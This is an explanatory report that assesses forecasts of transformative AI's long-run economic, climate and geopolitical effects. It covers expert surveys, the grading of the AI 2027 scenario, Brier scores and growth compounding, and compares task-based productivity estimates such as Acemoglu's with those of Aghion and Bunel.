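# How reliable are forecasts of transformative AI's long-run effects on the climate, the economy and geopolitics?

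## What these forecasts say and how they can be judged

Economists, climate modellers, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and foreign-policy analysts forecast how rich, warm and peaceful the world will be in 2050 or 2100, and what part AI will have played. Some survey experts, some run computer models of the economy, and some describe a possible future in prose. Their forecasts differ so much that many must be badly wrong.

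Forecasts differ most on economic growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. Economists call such rates explosive growth because they are many times faster than any in recent history. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares his suggestion with the modest boost that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects and with a historical trend of 2.07% a year. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, whose median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

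Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, emissions and warming. Under weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C by 2100 if it raises growth about as much as earlier information technology did. If it raises growth as much as an industrial revolution did, it adds 0.8°C, for total warming of 4.2°C.

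Forecasts of the balance of power differ just as much. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a poll of 447 geostrategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In the poll, 58% expected AI to match human cognitive abilities by 2036, but only 7% expected the United States to be the dominant power that year, and 4% expected China to be. Even if everyone who expected American or Chinese dominance also expected human-level AI, at least 47% of respondents expected such AI without either country being dominant.

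### What counts as transformative

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, and definitions differ in how much ability they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The Atlantic Council's question asked about a system that equals or beats people at any task, which is much harder to achieve. AGI in either sense could exist without yet having transformed society.

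The comparison with the industrial revolution is also imprecise, because forecasters who use it mean growth rates that differ by a factor of about five or more. In Ye and colleagues' model, an AI industrial revolution means that income per head grows by 4.1% a year in 2100, against 1.8% without AI. Sarma and colleagues note that other forecasters take transformative AI to mean a tenfold acceleration of growth, which would put it between 20% and 30% a year.

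### From capability to effect

A forecast of what AI will do to the world has three linked parts: what AI can do (capability), how far people and firms use it (deployment), and what changes as a result, whether in output, emissions or military power (effect). Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, and point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right.

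The gap between the links can be long. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may not be as slow, since firms can distribute software almost instantly and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power, so the two speeds are only partly comparable.

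Wide use of AI does not determine the size of its effect either, because bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI cannot speed up, limit the gain from the tasks it can. If AI instantly did the steps that used to take half of a process's time, and the other steps took as long as before, the process would still take half as long as it used to, however capable the AI became.

Geopolitical forecasts have the same problem. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and examines the consequences for the United States and China. It concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to apply the technology to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. Someone could therefore accept all of Aschenbrenner's dates for AGI and still agree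 with CNAS that AGI would not guarantee dominance.

Forecasters who agree that AI will be very powerful can still disagree sharply about economic growth. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his main expectation for the economy, which is growth of 5% a year until it does. That is much nearer to the economists' figures than to Aschenbrenner's 30%, even though Yudkowsky expects AI to be at least as powerful as Aschenbrenner does. A low growth forecast is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster expects AI to have limited capabilities.

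### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

Different kinds of statements about the future can be wrong in different ways. A scenario describes a possible future and need not give its probability. Climate researchers build many of their scenarios on the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five standard storylines of population, economic growth and technology. A scenario is faulty if its parts contradict each other, but not merely because it fails to come true. A set of scenarios is faulty if what happens falls outside the range the set covers.

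A projection is the result a model gives under stated assumptions. Ye and colleagues' figure of 4.2°C of warming is a projection that assumes a worldwide average carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising by 2.5% a year to about $43 in 2100. The model would be refuted if the world followed its assumptions and warmed by some other amount, but not if governments charged $200 a tonne and the world warmed by 2.5°C.

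A conditional forecast is a forecast of an outcome assuming that something else happens, such as rapid AI progress. Nobody can score it unless the condition comes true. Readers can also easily mistake it for a claim about causes. Karger and colleagues caution that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from other worlds in more than their AI, so growth of 3.5% in such a world would not all be due to AI.

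An unconditional forecast reflects everything the forecaster believes, including the likelihood of wars, ageing populations and a stall in AI progress, so it can be judged whatever happens. But it can be right by luck if the forecaster overestimates both AI's boost to growth and some drag on growth by the same amount.

The two sorts of forecast fit together by simple arithmetic. Take three invented forecasters who all expect growth of 2% a year if AI progress is not rapid:

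| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if it is rapid | Average over both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4% | 2.6% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 7.4% |
| C | 3% | 20% | 2.5% |

A and B agree about AI, but their forecasts differ by almost five percentage points. A and C disagree about both AI and its effects, yet a survey that asked each only for an average forecast would show them as agreeing. Medians hide even more. B's median growth forecast is 2%, because B gives rapid progress only a 30% chance, so a survey that asked only for medians would make B look like a sceptic.

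This is the reason to ask about each link separately. Karger and colleagues did so and found that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

### Calibration, base rates and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, if a forecaster gives ranges meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, about 80% of outcomes should fall inside them.

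The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Suppose an event really has a 90% chance. Over many such events, a forecaster who says 90% will average 0.09, one who says 100% will average 0.10, and one who says 50% will average 0.25. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is smallest when r equals p.

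A good score doesn't always show skill. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observes that anyone can look well calibrated by giving even odds on coin tosses. A fairer test is to compare forecasts with a simple rival method, usually the base rate, which is how often something of the same kind has happened in the past. For transformative AI, the base rate depends heavily on which past events count as the same kind. Counting years of American economic growth since 1950 gives a base rate of zero for growth of 30%, while counting upheavals on the scale of farming and industry gives two in roughly ten thousand years.

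A single outcome also can't show whether a probability estimate was sound. If someone gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2050 and it does arrive, the forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81, but the estimate may still have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Calibration can be judged only over many independent forecasts. Forecasts of economic growth, warming and geopolitical power that all rest on the same guess about AI are not independent, because they will tend to be right or wrong together.

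Polls are also hard to score. The 58% in the Atlantic Council's survey is a share of respondents and doesn't show how confident they were. They might all have been certain, or all only slightly more sure than not, and the two cases would deserve very different scores.

### Growth rates and compounding

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly rise after inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technical progress. A common approximation joins them:

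GDP growth ≈ TFP growth + γ × capital growth + (1 − γ) × labour growth

Here γ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. With γ at 0.4, TFP growth of 1%, capital growth of 3% and labour growth of 0.5% give GDP growth of 1 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 2.5% a year. A boom in data-centre construction can therefore raise GDP growth even if TFP does not grow, so an estimate of AI's effect on TFP is not directly comparable with a forecast of GDP.

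Small differences in a yearly rate become large ones over a generation, because each year's growth builds on the last.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after 25 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 164 |
| 4% | 18 | 267 |
| 15% | 5 | 3,292 |

Small errors in growth forecasts compound over time. If a forecaster predicts 4% annual economic growth and the actual rate is 2%, the economy after 25 years is nearly two-fifths smaller than forecast. After 75 years, roughly the time left until 2100, it has grown 4.4-fold instead of 19-fold, and any emissions projection based on that forecast is wrong too.

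The effect of a growth rate depends as much on how long it lasts as on how high it is. Three years of 30% growth enlarge an economy about as much as forty years of 2% growth, so the forecast "growth will reach 30%" is incomplete without a duration. A forecast about the level of GDP can also be mistaken for one about its growth rate. If AI makes GDP 10% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise have been, it has added an average of less than 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

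### Judging forecasts that have not come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050 or 2100, and waiting will not always help, because many old forecasts still cannot be scored. In 1964 forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the wording is too vague to tell whether that fulfils the prediction. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to check, and it was wrong, since the true figure was about 370. Muehlhauser found that, besides using vague wording, forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were, and there was seldom a simple method to compare their forecasts with. He concluded that these old forecasts teach us little about how accurate long-range forecasts are.

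The remaining evidence is indirect. Some individual links in a forecast's chain of reasoning can be checked decades before 2100, such as predictions of what AI will be able to do by a given year, how many firms will use it, or productivity in 2030. However, Sarma and colleagues judge that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration. Being right about one link is also weaker evidence for the whole forecast than it seems. Someone with an independent 80% chance of being right about each of three links gets all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

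A second body of evidence comes from the records of individual forecasters and from earlier forecasts of energy use, economic growth, new technologies and world politics that were precise enough to check. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, but most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the best-known source of such records, ran for one to six months. Their skill may or may not extend to forecasts twenty-five years ahead.

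Researchers can apply the other test immediately, by changing an assumption and seeing how much the forecast changes. If changing one input within reasonable bounds changes the result widely, the forecast mostly reflects the value chosen for that input. For example, Ye and colleagues' warming figures differ by 0.7°C depending on whether AI is treated as ordinary information technology or as an industrial revolution. However, this test covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary, and several models can agree because they share the same mistake.

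## Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Capability is the easiest of the three links to check early, because companies release new AI systems every few months and researchers soon test them. Some forecasts can already be checked, and their record is mixed. Forecasters have predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well, but AI researchers had expected AI's greatest success in mathematics so far to be decades away.

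### How forecasters arrive at a date

One way to forecast what AI will be able to do is to ask experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of this kind, which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the probability that it would exist by each of three fixed years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the overall forecast.

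Prediction markets pay people whose forecasts come true, and platforms such as Metaculus score forecasts for accuracy. Between 2023 and 2025, Metaculus's median date for AGI moved from 2039 to 2031. Platforms need questions that can eventually be settled, and Sarma and colleagues point out that such questions usually describe a narrower and easier target than AGI in the broad sense. Part of the gap between the platforms and the surveys therefore comes from how the questions are worded.

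Other forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, often using the human brain as a reference point, and project when a company could afford that much. The best-known model of this kind, "biological anchors", gave a median date of 2052. Grace and colleagues list it alongside other kinds of models, whose medians range from 2064 to after 3000.

These forecasts depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. Suppose the computation a company can afford grows tenfold every two years. If two forecasters disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much computation the brain does, their dates for when a company could match it will differ by six years. If growth is only tenfold every decade, the dates will differ by thirty years.

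The remaining method is to extrapolate a trend. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published a simple model that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that AI will have fully automated coding when uplift reaches 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

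But estimates of today's uplift vary widely. An experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average, which may well be too high. The same calculation gives 13 months with a starting value of 4 and 44 months with 1.04.

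### The jump in researchers' dates

Researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive hardly changed for several years. They gave it even odds by 2061 in a 2016 survey and by 2060 in a 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also reports 2060, from a 2019 survey that used a similar definition. But in the 2023 survey, the first of these after the launch of ChatGPT, researchers gave it even odds by 2047.

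The 13-year jump seems to reflect a real change in researchers' views. Grace and colleagues recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave almost the same date as the others. It is less clear that the new date is more accurate. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) already gave even odds for about 2040 to 2050, though for a less demanding definition of the AI being forecast.

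Rewording the question also changes the forecast date by more than the jump did. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year for each probability put even odds at 2040, while those asked to name a probability for each year put them at 2057. Another group, asked when machines could do every occupation instead of every task, gave 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Economists or climate modellers who take 2047 from this survey could have taken 2040, 2057 or 2116 instead. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when such AI would arrive.

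Their answers about mathematics were inconsistent too. One task was to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". Respondents thought AI would not have an even chance of doing this until after 2047, which is later than their date for machines that outdo people at everything. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve such a problem or produce theorems fit for top journals.

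On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that work on the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day. The proof does not strictly meet the survey's condition, because Alpöge guided the search. One early success also can't show that respondents were unreasonable about the date by which they gave AI a 50% chance. But they had ranked solving such a problem among the last things AI would manage, and three years later AI was contributing crucial steps to a solution.

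Researchers sometimes err in the other direction. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. The 2016 respondents had apparently been too optimistic about many narrow skills.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that by early 2026 progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

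The graders gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the authors predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted speed.

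The graders then combined the multipliers by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The graders prefer the category figure because they are mainly unsure how much capability a given amount of computing produces. This choice seems right, and it also makes their own forecast look worse.

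The separate results vary a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, the authors expected a score of 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- The leading American companies were at most about two months apart. In the scenario the leader is three to nine months ahead.
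- The length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The forecast of AI's effect on the speed of AI research also scored poorly, mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how large the effect was at the start. They explained this in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

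In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the method, and used about 75% as a working figure. The graders had changed what they counted, so this does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up relative to the scenario. They dropped the predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power, and split the speed-up of AI research into public and internal figures.

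The group uses the ratio to adjust its dates. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the world is following the scenario's path more slowly. The most important claim in *AI 2027* is that progress accelerates sharply once AI does most AI research. Nearly all the graded predictions concern the period before that, so a good score on them is weak evidence about the acceleration.

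Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their own AI 2027 predictions, and the closest thing to a second opinion comes from FutureSearch, whose forecasters helped with the original timelines. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists many parallels between the scenario and real events, but its author admits having no way to measure how many details were right. It also reports that by January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers had slipped to late 2029, and co-author Eli Lifland's to early 2032. In April both medians moved about a year and a half earlier, largely because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

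### The AI Digest survey

For a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers in the 2023 survey. They forecast the best score on five tests:

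| Test | Best score around the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

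These are good forecasts for a fast-moving field. The respondents expected large gains on every test and were nearly exact on two. They were furthest off on Cybench, where some had assumed that companies would hesitate to report high scores because these might suggest that their models could be used for cyberattacks.

They did worse on the survey's questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, for an average of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Three related questions are far too few to judge forecasters by, but these results don't show any skill.

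The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. Revenue and public opinion reflect AI's deployment and effects, so even people who forecast capability well can overestimate or underestimate these later stages.

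Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted a year of test results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so those results do little to settle who is right about 2050. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about what they mean. The RE-Bench tasks, for instance, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Someone who thinks this difference matters a great deal can predict the score correctly and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

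The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a longer record. Its authors make predictions for the coming year and later grade them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. We can learn little from this 48% hit rate because the predictions had no stated probabilities, and the same rate would be poor for safe predictions but impressive for bold ones.

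### Models that nobody else has checked

Besides the shortage of resolved forecasts, Sarma and colleagues find in their RAND review that the field's influential models have had little independent checking. A single team or individual usually builds each model, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test different assumptions. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers then checked and revised it, but the history of *AI 2027* supports its finding.

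The error in the published graph is one example. Another is that the AI Futures Project long left out of its model the time it takes to retrain an AI system after an improvement in method, which made very fast progress look more likely than it should have. The group also didn't say clearly until August 2026 that its dates don't allow for governments slowing AI down. It deserves credit for publishing these corrections, and anyone can change the model's settings online. But the modellers found these problems in their own work, and outsiders might have found them sooner.

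Sarma and colleagues trust the direction in which forecasts have moved more than any particular date, since surveys, markets and models have all shifted towards earlier dates. But these sources are not independent, because the people behind them read the same news and often use the same data on computing power. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when three methods of estimating when coding would be automated gave similar answers, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. His group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

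### How studies of effects handle uncertain capability

Any forecast of AI's effects on growth, emissions or the balance of power requires an assumption about what AI will be able to do. Predicted dates for AI capabilities are unreliable, so most researchers avoid relying on a single date.

Some forecasters describe several levels of AI and work out what would follow from each, as Karger and colleagues did in their survey of economists. This lets economists estimate the economic effects without first predicting AI's progress, but it does not show how likely each level is. Real AI may also fit none of the descriptions. It might, for example, help prove the Riemann hypothesis but be unable to wire a house. Economists who picture different mixtures of abilities will give different answers to the same question.

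Another approach is to place AI between two historical examples, as Ye and colleagues did with information technology and the industrial revolution. This doesn't require a forecast of capability. But because the examples describe only growth, no test score can show which is nearer the truth. Growth could also fall outside the range. AI could add less to growth than computers did, and Aschenbrenner's 30% a year is far above the industrial case. The range also comes without probabilities, so readers may assume that the middle is the most likely outcome, though nothing in the method supports that.

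A modeller can instead draw the uncertain inputs at random. In the coding example, the modeller would draw today's uplift, its doubling time and the level needed for full automation from ranges of plausible values, calculate the date, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach automated coding by 2030 is the estimated probability of reaching it by then. This is the only one of the four approaches that produces probabilities directly, but they reflect only the uncertainty that the modeller put in. If fast AI progress also tends to bring fast adoption, a model that draws the two separately will produce too few extreme outcomes. Every run also uses the same equations, so an error in them affects every run. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers at the AI Futures Project, got a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 from his own version of its model. He cut this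 to 60%, partly to allow for whatever the model leaves out.

The last approach is to tell one detailed story, as in *AI 2027*. The writers must say how one event leads to another, including how companies and governments react, and the story can be detailed enough to grade within a year. But it leaves out every other path, and a story with twenty independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of being right in all of them. A story may also differ from what its writers expect. In *AI 2027*, AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, but when the scenario came out, the median forecast of Lifland, one of its authors, was 2030 for that milestone. A growth or emissions study that took its dates from the story would therefore place the milestone about three years before Lifland's median.

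## Estimating the economic gain task by task

Most economists who estimate AI's effect on productivity start from today's tasks rather than from a date for AGI. They ask which tasks AI could do or speed up, how many of those it would be profitable to use AI for, and how much money that would save. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, developed the version of this method that most others have adapted, and his inputs imply that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, responded to an early draft by putting different numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

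### From the cost of a task to the productivity of an economy

Suppose that of every $100 an economy spends on production, $10 goes on answering customers' questions, and AI makes that work 20% cheaper. The economy can now produce for $98 what used to cost $100. TFP has therefore risen by about 2%, which is the task's share of spending (10%) times the fall in its cost (20%). If AI makes several tasks cheaper, their contributions add up:

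TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of spending × fall in cost)

This is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It holds for small changes in an economy with competitive markets. When a task gets cheaper, firms reorganise to use more of it. But if they were already producing in the cheapest way, a small reorganisation saves almost nothing beyond the direct saving, so the spending shares are enough and no model of the reorganisation is needed.

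Nobody has cost data for every task, so Acemoglu works with averages and splits the calculation into four inputs:

TFP gain ≈ exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of costs

The first two inputs together give the share of the economy that AI affects, and the last two give the average cost saving there.

### Why the same formula gives 0.07 and 0.68

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. Acemoglu's 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in an American database of occupations by how much of each a language model could do. Aghion and Bunel use 60%, from a study of the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they involve. That study did not measure shares of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the exposed share of GDP would be similar to its figure.

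The profitable share is the fraction of exposed tasks on which AI would be worth its cost. Acemoglu's figure of 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) and is based on prices at the time. Aghion and Bunel object that computing keeps getting cheaper. They use a share of about 50%, which the same study projects after ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%.

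The estimates of labour saving come from experiments in which some workers used AI and others did not. Acemoglu averages a 14% gain in customer service and a 40% gain in professional writing, which gives 27%. Aghion and Bunel count the customer-service gain as 25%, because it grew over the first few months, and add an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster, which brings their average to 40%. Acemoglu left out the programming experiment because its task was so narrowly defined. Both estimates treat a gain in output per hour as an equal fall in cost, which overstates the saving. A worker who gets 40% more done in an hour costs 29% less per piece of work.

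The last input is needed because the experiments measure savings on labour, and firms also pay for offices and machines. Aghion and Bunel use 57%, a figure they took from Acemoglu. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison that lets readers enter their own numbers, lists Acemoglu's figure as 53.5%.

The two calculations are then:

- Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years
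- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8% over ten years

To show where the gap comes from, each figure in the last column of the table is Acemoglu's estimate with only that row's input replaced.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's yearly gain with their input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 0.20 points |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 0.14 points |
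| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.07 points |

The exposed share matters most, followed by the profitable share. Changing any one input still leaves Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 far below 0.68. But the inputs are multiplied together, so three disagreements, each no larger than a factor of three, produce a tenfold difference. Aghion and Bunel found that the studies available in 2024 could support any estimate from 0.07 to 1.24.

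Part of the gap comes from different readings of the same data. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, started from the same ratings as Acemoglu but got an exposed share of 40%. Eloundou and colleagues had sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the task AI could do: none, up to half, 50–90%, 90–99% or all. For convenience, they also gave the groups scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took these scores for the percentage of the task that AI could do. Since he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, he left out the middle group, which had a score of 0.5. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better. Putting 40% into Acemoglu's calculation doubles his result to 0.13 points a year.

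### Other estimates on the same scale

Arnon starts with Acemoglu's 23% for the profitable share, but assumes that AI spreads gradually and improves. The labour saving rises from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and the affected share of GDP rises from just under 10% to about 15%. TFP is 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would have been without AI, and 3.7% higher in 2075. The boost to annual TFP growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades, because firms run out of new tasks to use AI for.

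Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calculate the gain sector by sector. The OECD's *Miracle or myth* (2024) puts the gain for the United States at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) assume that AI raises productivity by 30% on the tasks where firms use it. They count 50% to 80% of tasks as exposed to AI in finance, software and similar services, but only about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. In their scenarios, 30% to 60% of American firms use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads as slowly as electricity did or as fast as mobile phones.

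Their estimate for the United States and Britain is 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, against 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the exposed industries and slower adoption. These figures are for labour productivity (output per unit of labour), which rises by more than total factor productivity (TFP) because firms also invest more per worker. In the OECD's 2024 study, labour productivity rose about one and a half times as much as TFP, so 0.4 to 1.3 corresponds to roughly 0.25 to 0.85 points of TFP. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a later version covering 65 American industries, puts the TFP gain at up to 0.9 points.

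The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026) includes international trade in its estimates and finds that countries slow to adopt AI still gain, because AI used elsewhere makes their imports cheaper. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related formula within a larger model. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030 and does not assign them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks, does 60% of the work on them, and more than doubles productivity where it is used.

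| Estimate | Extra TFP growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton), average to 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | up to 0.9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, to 2030: modest / substantial / extreme | 0.12 / 0.51 / 2.10 |

The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the American government's official budget forecasts, is near the bottom of this range. It expects AI to add 0.1 points a year, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

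Apart from the extreme scenario, every estimate is below one percentage point a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Acemoglu, Arnon and the OECD economists all use the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and nearly all the estimates draw on the same few experiments.

### Inputs from 2023

Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks with the language models of 2023 in mind. The OECD's broader measure of exposure adds software built on those models, but doesn't allow for better models. AI has since improved so much, including at everyday computer use, that the ratings must now understate how much desk work it can do.

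This can change the result only up to a point, though. Rated exposure is 9% in construction and 3% in cleaning and grounds maintenance, and a better language model does little to raise those figures. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all labour tasks and almost half of all cognitive work, which implies that cognitive work makes up a little over 60% of the total. Aghion and Bunel's 60% is therefore about as high as exposure can go without capable robots. Replacing Acemoglu's 20% with a higher exposure figure can thus at most triple his estimate.

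The profitable share looks more dated. Acemoglu's 23% is an estimate for image-reading software at the prices of a few years ago, and he applies it to all kinds of AI for a decade. Replacing it with 50%, using Arnon's 40% for exposure, and keeping Acemoglu's other two inputs gives a gain of 0.29 percentage points a year, which is four times his own estimate and within the OECD's range.

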